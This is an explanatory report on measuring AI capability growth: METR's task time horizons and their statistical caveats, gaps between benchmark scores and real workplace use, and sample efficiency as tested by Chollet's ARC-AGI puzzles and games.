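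Some of the improvement came from better recovery after mistakes. The team sorted failed runs by cause, using 31 from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 from o1. GPT-4 repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of its runs, and o1 did so in only two. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early.

In January 2026 METR released a larger suite of 228 tasks, including 31 that would take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The trend in task length since 2019 hardly changed, but the trend since 2023 became steeper, mainly because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so part of the apparent speedup came from changing the test.

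By February 2026 models had nearly outgrown the new suite too, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model usually fails, and the suite had few of those left. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, it warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

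In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published results from METR's updated suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, as well as open-ended tasks on which models do worse. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

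| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
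| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | no figure |

Every row except the last comes from the January 2026 suite. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably a little high, because a fitting mistake that METR corrected in March had inflated recent models' horizons.

Small differences in doubling time make large differences in annual growth:

| Suite | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
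|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | 212 days | 3.3 times |
| March 2025, with later models added | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | recent models | about 110 days | 10 times |

The November rate is between the two January rates, so the horizon, like METR's capability index, seems to have kept up its recent pace without speeding up further.

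### Other kinds of work

METR's main suite mixes cybersecurity, software and machine learning tasks, so its trend averages across all three. METR found similar exponential trends in several other kinds of work, but the horizons themselves differ widely. Horizons for math are close to those for software. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon for software would manage screen tasks of only three to eight minutes. In a note for METR, Kwa estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

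Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs with engineers' estimates of how long each should take. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the estimates were too short for the easiest repairs, which would make the weaker, older models look worse than they were and the growth look faster.

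On some tasks the method doesn't work. METR found that how long people took to answer questions about videos was a poor predictor of whether a model would answer them correctly. The price of a freelance programming job should roughly reflect hours of work, but OpenAI found no relation between price and how often models could do the job, and Kwa still doesn't know why.

A critic replying to METR in the AI news outlet Transformer argues that the trends in other domains add little support, because many of the human times are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks and AI companies train their models heavily for all these benchmarks. If the same errors affect every trend, agreement among them is weak evidence. This is a fair objection to counting the trends as independent evidence, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why they exist, since wrong human times wouldn't by themselves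 make newer models succeed more often.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI largely from which models passed it, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does for whole benchmarks. They then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

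In METR's suite, difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with the time tasks take people, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves by hiding some groups of tasks, fitting on the rest and predicting the hidden results. Their curves predicted better than METR's kind of curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from six models, mostly from GPT-4's era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of those models, the new estimate lies outside METR's 95% range.

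Still, METR's chart is a good record of how capable models have become, even where it gives the wrong task length. Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model a single ability score that isn't expressed in human time. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, more closely than the pair's corrected horizons did. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, because release dates play no part in fitting the horizons.

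They also found that repeated runs agree more often than METR's method assumes. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one model on one task would be all passes or all fails. The observed figure was 83%, which fits the pattern METR described for GPT-5. Eight runs on one task therefore give much less information than one run on each of eight tasks.

### How much depends on the curve

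A model's horizon can fall when its results improve. In a March note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9.

This happens because the curve has only one slope. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, perhaps by misreading an instruction, and the formula gives such failures almost no probability. Fitting them makes the whole curve shallower, which raises it at the long end, where there are few tasks to constrain it. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon is shorter but the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours.

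The fitting mistake that METR corrected that month had a similar effect. METR's software included a penalty that favored shallow curves, and removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Barry tried about ten other reasonable curves. Switching curves changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The estimates for other models changed less, because more of the suite was still difficult for them. A version with one slope for all models predicted unseen tasks best, so Nguyen and Fithian used it as their baseline.

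The choice of tasks mattered about as much. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers can't train on them, but all the RE-Bench tasks are public. Using only private tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to just over 7 hours, while most other models' horizons changed by 5–10%. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks. Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at RE-Bench's kind of problem, which is to make something run better or faster. So a handful of tasks can change a leading model's horizon by several hours.

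All these results fall within METR's published ranges, which typically extend a factor of two in each direction and are wider for the strongest models. The difference between a horizon of 12 hours and one of 10 is therefore too small to show which model is better.

### Errors in the human times

METR's curve treats each task's human time as exact, but the times vary a lot. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

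Random errors like these don't all cancel. Suppose 20 tasks each really take 8 hours, but the recorded times scatter between 3 and 24. The tasks recorded as 24 hours are the most overestimated, so a model that passes them seems to have handled longer work than it has. Barry's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though he is very unsure of the size of the effect.

Leaving out failed attempts pushes the estimates in the other direction, toward shorter times. Of the 558 attempts that people made on the longer tasks in the 2025 paper, 286 succeeded, and METR times a task using only the successes. Someone who worked for six hours without finishing needs more than six hours for the task, so dropping that attempt leaves only the faster workers. METR says it drops failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

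*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with the failed attempts included, which raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the 95% ranges by 14%. If METR's workers were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

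The doubling time is steadier because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every human time is half what it should be, every horizon is too, and the trend line moves down without changing slope. At the November rate, correcting the error would change the date at which models reach any given horizon by less than four months.

The slope does change if the error grows with the length of the task. Suppose a model's horizon appears to rise from 1 hour to 10 hours in a year, doubling every 3.6 months. If the tasks listed as 10 hours really take 5, the true doubling time is 5.2 months. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, so nobody can rule out an error of that size. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, raised this problem about the acceleration in 2025.

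If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, however, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short and the real growth would be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

### Tasks too long to time

Timing people on much longer tasks would take a great deal of work. METR counts a month as 167 working hours. If half of all attempts fail, METR would need eight people and about 1,300 hours to get four successful attempts at a month-long task. Ten such tasks would take more than 13,000 hours, five times the total for the original paper.

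Experts can estimate the times instead, as they already do for most of METR's long tasks. By Barry's figures, an expert's estimate is only a little less accurate than timing one person, and independent errors average out over many tasks. But Barry could check the estimates only on tasks that someone had completed under timed conditions. Nobody knows whether experts are as accurate about tasks that take a month as about tasks that take an afternoon. If they share a tendency to guess too low, averaging won't remove it.

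It also becomes less clear what a month-long task is. Most projects of that length involve several people, while METR's tasks are for one person working alone. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job with no feedback. METR's suite can't answer this because it had no tasks that involve conversation with a person.

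Even if the human times are accurate, going from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon might not be as large an advance as going from a day to a week. Nguyen and Fithian point out that AI difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond the 30 hours covered by the tasks they studied. If there is another range where difficulty barely rises, the horizon could jump from a week to two months with very little improvement in the models. If difficulty rises steeply instead, progress could seem to stall.

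METR could report ability scores instead of hours. These scores don't depend on human times, and they would show whether one model is stronger than another and roughly whether progress is steady. But they wouldn't show how models compare with people, which is the reason for using human time.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead compares models with how often people succeed. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so requiring a 50% success rate from AI at every length makes the standard stricter, relative to people, as tasks get longer. A horizon based on human success rates would probably show faster progress. However, it depends heavily on METR's record of human failures, some of which had nothing to do with difficulty. The horizon in the title is more than 800,000 years, and the measure stops being useful once a model matches people at every length, because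 the horizon is then infinite.

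## Whether finishing benchmark tasks means finishing real work

When METR published its first chart in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. Plenty of office work consists of shorter tasks, yet the model couldn't take over such a job. Kwa and colleagues wrote that the best AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's. They said it was unclear how the rapid gains they had measured corresponded to real-world impact.

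Part of the explanation is that a program has to mark each result as a pass or a fail, so the task needs a definite goal, and the instructions have to contain everything a newcomer needs. The newsletter *Understanding AI* objects that much human work isn't so well-defined, self-contained or easy to verify. An employee who hears "fix the report before Thursday" has to know which report, who will read it and what the readers disliked last time. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark's design isn't good enough for the role it has taken on as an indicator of AI progress.

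The missing context also affects the human side of the comparison, because METR's times are for people new to a project, who can take many times as long as its own staff.

### When people judge the whole result

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work that tidy tests leave out, such as information scattered over several places. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones that took people equally long, but they improved at similar rates on both. Messiness therefore seems to lower the horizon without much changing how fast it grows.

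In August 2025 METR published a more direct test, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source software projects. The tasks take an experienced developer a little over an hour on average. The model's code passed the projects' own automatic tests 38% of the time, roughly what a one-hour horizon would predict. METR's reviewers then read the code as a project's maintainers would and found none of it fit to use as it stood, because it lacked proper tests or documentation or was untidy. Repairing the code that had passed would have taken 20 to 30 minutes per task, about a third of the time a person needs for the whole task.

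That evidence comes from one model and very few tasks. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs. The results, published in March 2026, suggest that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the automatic tests. This estimate adjusts for the maintainers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human repairs their projects had once accepted.

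The agents had only one attempt, while a person can read a maintainer's comments on rejected code and try again. So the study doesn't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. But it found that a benchmark's pass rate can be about twice the share of results that someone could use unchanged.

### Tasks that need judgment

A careful reader can quickly notice some errors in code, but it takes longer to find out whether someone chose the right problem. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, when progress is easy to verify, such as rebuilding an existing program or looking for security flaws. The agents did much worse when the work required strategic judgment or anticipating what an opponent would do.

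A test of Claude Mythos 5 that month had similar results. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to aim for and which information to prioritize. By September METR had a regular task of this kind, called Sunlight, in which an agent does research and writes it up. METR (2026) used Sunlight and a test of conceptual argument to assess Mythos 5.1.

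The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes more tasks that require judgment. In one, models design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the designs. No program can check whether a design measures something worth measuring or anticipates how a model might pass without having the ability being tested. Models did worse than people at another of the tasks, scoring philosophical arguments.

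The results on evaluation design are mixed. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR's staff didn't consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. The summary also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar marks a competent attempt and the staff would only use something better. Models are improving at this work, but a doubling time can't be calculated from verbal ratings. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

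AI systems may improve more slowly at work that is hard to check, because reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt. A program can score proofs or code thousands of times an hour, but a choice of research direction may take a year to prove right or wrong. The acceleration Epoch AI found was in measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's original suite consists of checkable tasks, so its trend may describe progress on the kind of work that developers find easiest to train models to do.

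METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 in September and considered it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### What agents finish inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can study this question by looking at the real work their own staff give to agents. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) uses records of staff sessions with agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded in each session and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by estimated time and tracked each group from January to July.

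Success rates generally rose in several of the groups, but over the last six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. METR's agents have to finish without help.

The sample isn't representative of OpenAI's work. Researchers presumably delegate tasks that they expect an agent to manage, which makes the agents look better. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced. OpenAI also left out sessions whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and hard-to-judge tasks may be the ones that agents do badly. But as agents improve, people trust them with harder tasks, so a steady success rate in one group can hide progress.

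The researchers' behavior suggests they find the agents valuable. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices, and agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with failed experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

OpenAI also announced in the September report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with the success rates, because the definition allows for human direction and doesn't include how often the system succeeds.

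OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled *The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. Udinmwen (2026) gives some of its figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Since the same agents did both kinds of work at the same company, a single horizon for "research" averages over large differences.

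Google's figures come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its tests. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the card as updated on 13 October.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared these internal figures, the longest tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google, with the benchmark trend. To get that trend, Naam converted the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, into time horizons on METR's scale. Naam also compared the internal figures with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

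| Source of the estimated 80% horizon | Times OpenAI's internal horizon | Times Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, for the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI, for the leading models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the last two ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or the extended METR trend implied, so the gap widened. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no internal data, but thinks they should now change their minds.

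Twelve minutes is startlingly short for agents that can solve research-level mathematics, but that figure requires an 80% success rate. OpenAI's figure of 46% success on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. METR's 50% horizon for models like GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, so the gap at that level would be about twentyfold, which is smaller than the gap at 80% but still very large.

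### How much of the gap is real

Naam's addendum answers several objections, including that some of the tasks employees set may be impossible. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to recover deleted data. METR's suite has far less of this problem because its designers check that tasks can be done.

Impossible tasks shorten the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. The system in the last section's example has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. If 15% of its tasks became impossible, it could never succeed more than 85% of the time. To reach 80% overall, it would have to complete 94% of the possible tasks, so its 80% horizon would fall to about 10 minutes. Its 50% horizon would fall to about 2 hours 40 minutes.

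These results are similar to OpenAI's 12 minutes and two hours, so a modest share of impossible tasks could account for much of the shortfall at 80%, though nobody outside the company knows the share. It would explain much less of the gap at 50%, so the 50% horizon is the better one to debate. An employer might reply that real work also includes impossible requests, and that a good employee would say within a few minutes that a request can't be fulfilled. The classifier may have recorded such an answer as a failure.

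Another objection is that the ECI is a poor basis for estimating hours. The index and METR's horizons agreed well in 2025, but the leading models have since outgrown METR's earlier task suites, so the conversion has to extrapolate from the old relation. Small errors in the index also become large errors in hours. The best ECI score has been rising about 19 points a year while horizons have grown about tenfold a year, so each point corresponds to about 13% more task length, and a five-point error changes the estimate by a factor of 1.8.

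But that isn't nearly enough to remove a 33-fold gap, which would take an error of about 29 points, more than the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The converted figures also look reasonable compared with METR's own. If OpenAI's internal horizon is 12 minutes, 33 times that is 6.6 hours at 80% success. The 50% horizon is usually four or five times longer, which gives 26 to 33 hours, not far from a working week.

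A weaker point in the comparison is that the two sides may not measure hours the same way. METR counts the hours a task would take a newcomer. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long the task would take someone who already works there, the two scales differ by the factor of 5 to 18 that METR found between its contractors and its staff. Dividing Naam's ratio of 33 by that factor leaves a gap of about two to seven times. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for differences between individuals could widen or narrow that gap further. So most of Naam's ratio may come from comparing newcomers' hours with insiders' hours.

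That would justify METR's measurements, but not the way many people use them. Employers want to know what an AI can do in place of staff who know the company's code and customers. A "one-week" model that does a few hours of an experienced employee's work is useful, but forecasts that count it as a week of that employee's work will be wrong by about the factor Naam calculated. A constant factor between the two scales wouldn't change the doubling time, so it can't explain why OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the benchmarks predicted. But four months is a short period for measuring a trend, and the shift towards harder tasks would slow the internal figure's growth.

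The third reply in Naam's addendum is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain why the ratios for the leading models are about four times those for matching models, but not the 33 and the 41, which compare each company's internal figure with an estimate for its own model. The public evidence for a large lead is also thin, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the ECI within weeks of its release.

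Anthropic could still have much longer internal horizons, either because it has unreleased models or because its staff use agents differently. Naam notes that the company hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. METR saw internal evidence at Anthropic, but outsiders can't judge because METR's assessment is partly redacted.

### Measures based on paid work

The claim can also be tested on paid work, where someone has already decided that the result is worth money. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, contains tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. Experienced people in the same occupation compare an AI's result with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. By March 2026 OpenAI had reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

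The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published a month after GDPval, produced a very different result. It contains 240 complete freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis, half of which took the original freelancers more than 11 hours. A project counts as completed if a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best agent at the time completed 2.5% of the projects.

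Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither result shows what the strongest ones can do in late 2026. But the two results date from almost the same time, so it is still useful to compare nearly half with 2.5%. Each GDPval task is one well-specified piece of work with instructions and reference files, and graders choose between two finished results. A freelance project may need a dozen files that fit together, and one corrupted drawing can make the whole delivery worthless. Many of those projects also involve images, video or 3D models, which language models handle much less well than text. Tasks that count as paid work can differ from one another about as much as METR's tasks differ from an office job.

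How people use AI provides a rougher check. Axios' *Google* (2026) reports on a study of 14.65 million interactions with Google's AI products. People in jobs that account for 90% of US employment used them, but the average worker used them for only 21% of tasks. Less than a tenth of Gemini interactions seemed aimed at automating non-routine intellectual work. This is weak evidence for Naam's view that agents do less in practice than on tests, because people often take years to change how they work and many use other companies' products.

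### Timing people and AI on the same work

The disagreement would be much smaller if a company timed its employees and its agents on the same tasks. It would draw the tasks at random from everything the staff do, including those they would never think to give an agent. An employee would do each task, and an agent would do it alone with access to the same files and messages. Colleagues who didn't know whether the employee or the agent had produced each result would then decide whether they would use it.

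This study wouldn't be very expensive by the standards of these companies. Measuring a success rate of around 80% to within five points takes about 250 tasks. If the tasks average six hours each, staff would spend about 1,500 hours on them, less than the 2,529 hours that went into METR's first paper. The employees' attempts would also show which tasks are impossible, and their times would replace the classifier's estimates. Having newcomers attempt some of the same tasks would show how much knowing the company matters.

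Finding people to work without AI is difficult. When METR tried to time software developers with and without AI, some held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up, according to its February 2026 progress report. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time they spend on any one task is hard to define. METR is considering automated analysis of agents' transcripts instead, which is close to what OpenAI does. A company could make that method more trustworthy by timing people on a small random share of the tasks and checking how far off the automated estimates are.

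## Learning from less: sample efficiency

A newcomer who needs a week for a task this month may need only a day for a similar one next month. METR's time horizons don't measure this improvement, because METR times people who are new to each project and the models it tests start every task afresh. Some researchers think the most important thing to measure is sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. Large AI models have long looked worse than people by this measure.

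### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that would also help with other tasks. Deep Blue beat Kasparov because its engineers had built chess knowledge and search methods into it, and it could do nothing else.

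More practice data can also increase skill. Chollet imagines a program that stores every situation it has seen with a good response to each, and responds to a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With unlimited practice, this program could master any video game, but it would be useless at everything else.

He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains new skills. In simplified form:

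intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are the share of a task's solution that the system had before practice. Experience is the share it gained from practice, counting only information that was relevant and new to it. Generalization difficulty is high when the simplest rule that fits the practice examples gives little help with the test.

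Suppose two systems get full marks on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both started with a tenth of the solution. One needed practice worth another tenth, so it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 2.5. The other needed practice worth nine-tenths, so it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. Their exam marks are the same, but by the formula the first is five times as intelligent at this task.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because it measures a solution by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and no general method can find that length. The definition is more useful as a guide to designing tests.

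Chollet wanted such tests to be fair to people and machines, which means giving both the same priors. He relied on a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with a few basic assumptions. They expect objects to hold together and keep existing, and some things to act on goals, and they have a rough sense of small numbers and geometry. A fair test would use these and avoid words, arrows, pictures of cats and anything else that people learn later.

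He also doubted that human intelligence is universal. People are very good at finding a short route through a few dots on a page, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. So he proposed measuring machines on the range of problems that people can handle.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence comes down to learning efficiently, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. The doubt is reasonable, since a surgeon near retirement may learn new techniques slowly and still have judgment that patients value highly. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, which is used on new problems, from crystallized intelligence, which comes from experience. Chollet chose to measure fluid intelligence and didn't claim that his definition was the only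 valid one.

### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

Chollet published the definition with a test now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. A rule, such as "fill in every closed shape", turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle uses a different rule, and people take about 30 seconds to solve one. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its rules have several steps and people take about five minutes per puzzle.

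For years, ARC-AGI-1 was very hard for machines. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that the winner of the first contest in 2020 solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of short programs. The contest record rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, according to ARC Prize (2024). That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. The foundation first estimated that the cheaper run cost about $20 a puzzle, and later raised its estimate to about $200.

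AI scores rose much faster on ARC-AGI-2. In April 2025 o3 scored about 3%, while ordinary people averaged 60% (*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*). By late December the startup Poetiq had used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to reach 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 per puzzle (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 2025).

Entrants in the annual contest have to run their systems offline on limited hardware, so their costs are far lower. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner got 24% at about 20 cents a puzzle. In December 2026 the winner got 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

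| Test | Released | Early machine score | Best score by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (April 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 100% |

The last column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 first on all three tests, tied with several other models on ARC-AGI-1.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers, deliberately or not, may have achieved some of this by training models on similar puzzles, rather than by making them better at learning from a few examples. A model can write new puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the successful attempts, and this can scale to millions of puzzles. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors ARC uses, although nobody had told it about colors or mentioned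 ARC. By Chollet's formula, a system that has practised on a million similar puzzles deserves less credit than a person who has never seen one.

The comparison with people is also imperfect. The foundation calls its puzzles 100% solvable by humans because at least two people solved each one, but that doesn't mean any one person could solve them all. The 1,729 online workers who were given the original ARC puzzles averaged 76% on the easier set and 64% on the harder one, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*.

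### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells, can take a handful of actions, and must work out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

The number of actions a player takes is a direct measure of experience. A player who understands the game after ten moves has learned more from each move than one who needs a hundred. For each level the score is

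level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the median number among people who finished the level. If people needed 10 actions and the AI took 20, it gets 25%, and if it took 100, it gets 1%. Scores for beating people stop rising a little above 100%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a player that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%.

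The measure counts button presses but not the thinking between them, so a model can spend an hour on calculations before a single press without penalty. This is right for sample efficiency, but it leaves out a large difference in the resources used for thinking.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In September, less than six months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need to explore far more than people. Instead, the strongest models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently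 as people do.

Scores depend heavily on the software around the model. In the foundation's standard setup, the only reasoning a model keeps from one move to the next is what it writes as notes in its reply. A second setup lets it keep the rest too. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the second. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, and that Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard score, 81.2%.

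The second setup seems closer to the conditions people had, since they could remember what they had done on earlier moves. Some of the early gap between people and machines therefore came from the machines' forgetting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

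The human baseline also overstates how well people do, because h comes only from those who completed a level. GPT-6 Astra therefore beat the median of the people who succeeded, and an average member of the public would score well below 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. People finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did.

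A model that learns in few moves can still be expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The energy a person's brain used per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

ARC Prize doesn't regard GPT-6 Astra's result as artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It is working on ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether a system can come up with new ideas.

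### How much people and models read

At 250 words a minute, a person reading nonstop for 80 years would cover about 10 billion words. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words, which is more than 1,000 times as many.

Children learn to speak from far less. In the 1980s the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded 42 American families for an hour a month. From the recordings they estimated that children hear 13 to 45 million words by age four, depending on the family. Later researchers gave children small recorders to wear all day and found that adults around a typical child say about 12,000 words a day, or 18 million in four years.

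| Learner | Words |
|---|---|
| Child, to age four | 13 to 45 million |
| Model in the BabyLM contest | up to 100 million |
| Person reading nonstop for 80 years | 10 billion |
| GPT-3 | about 225 billion |
| Kimi K2 | about 12 trillion |

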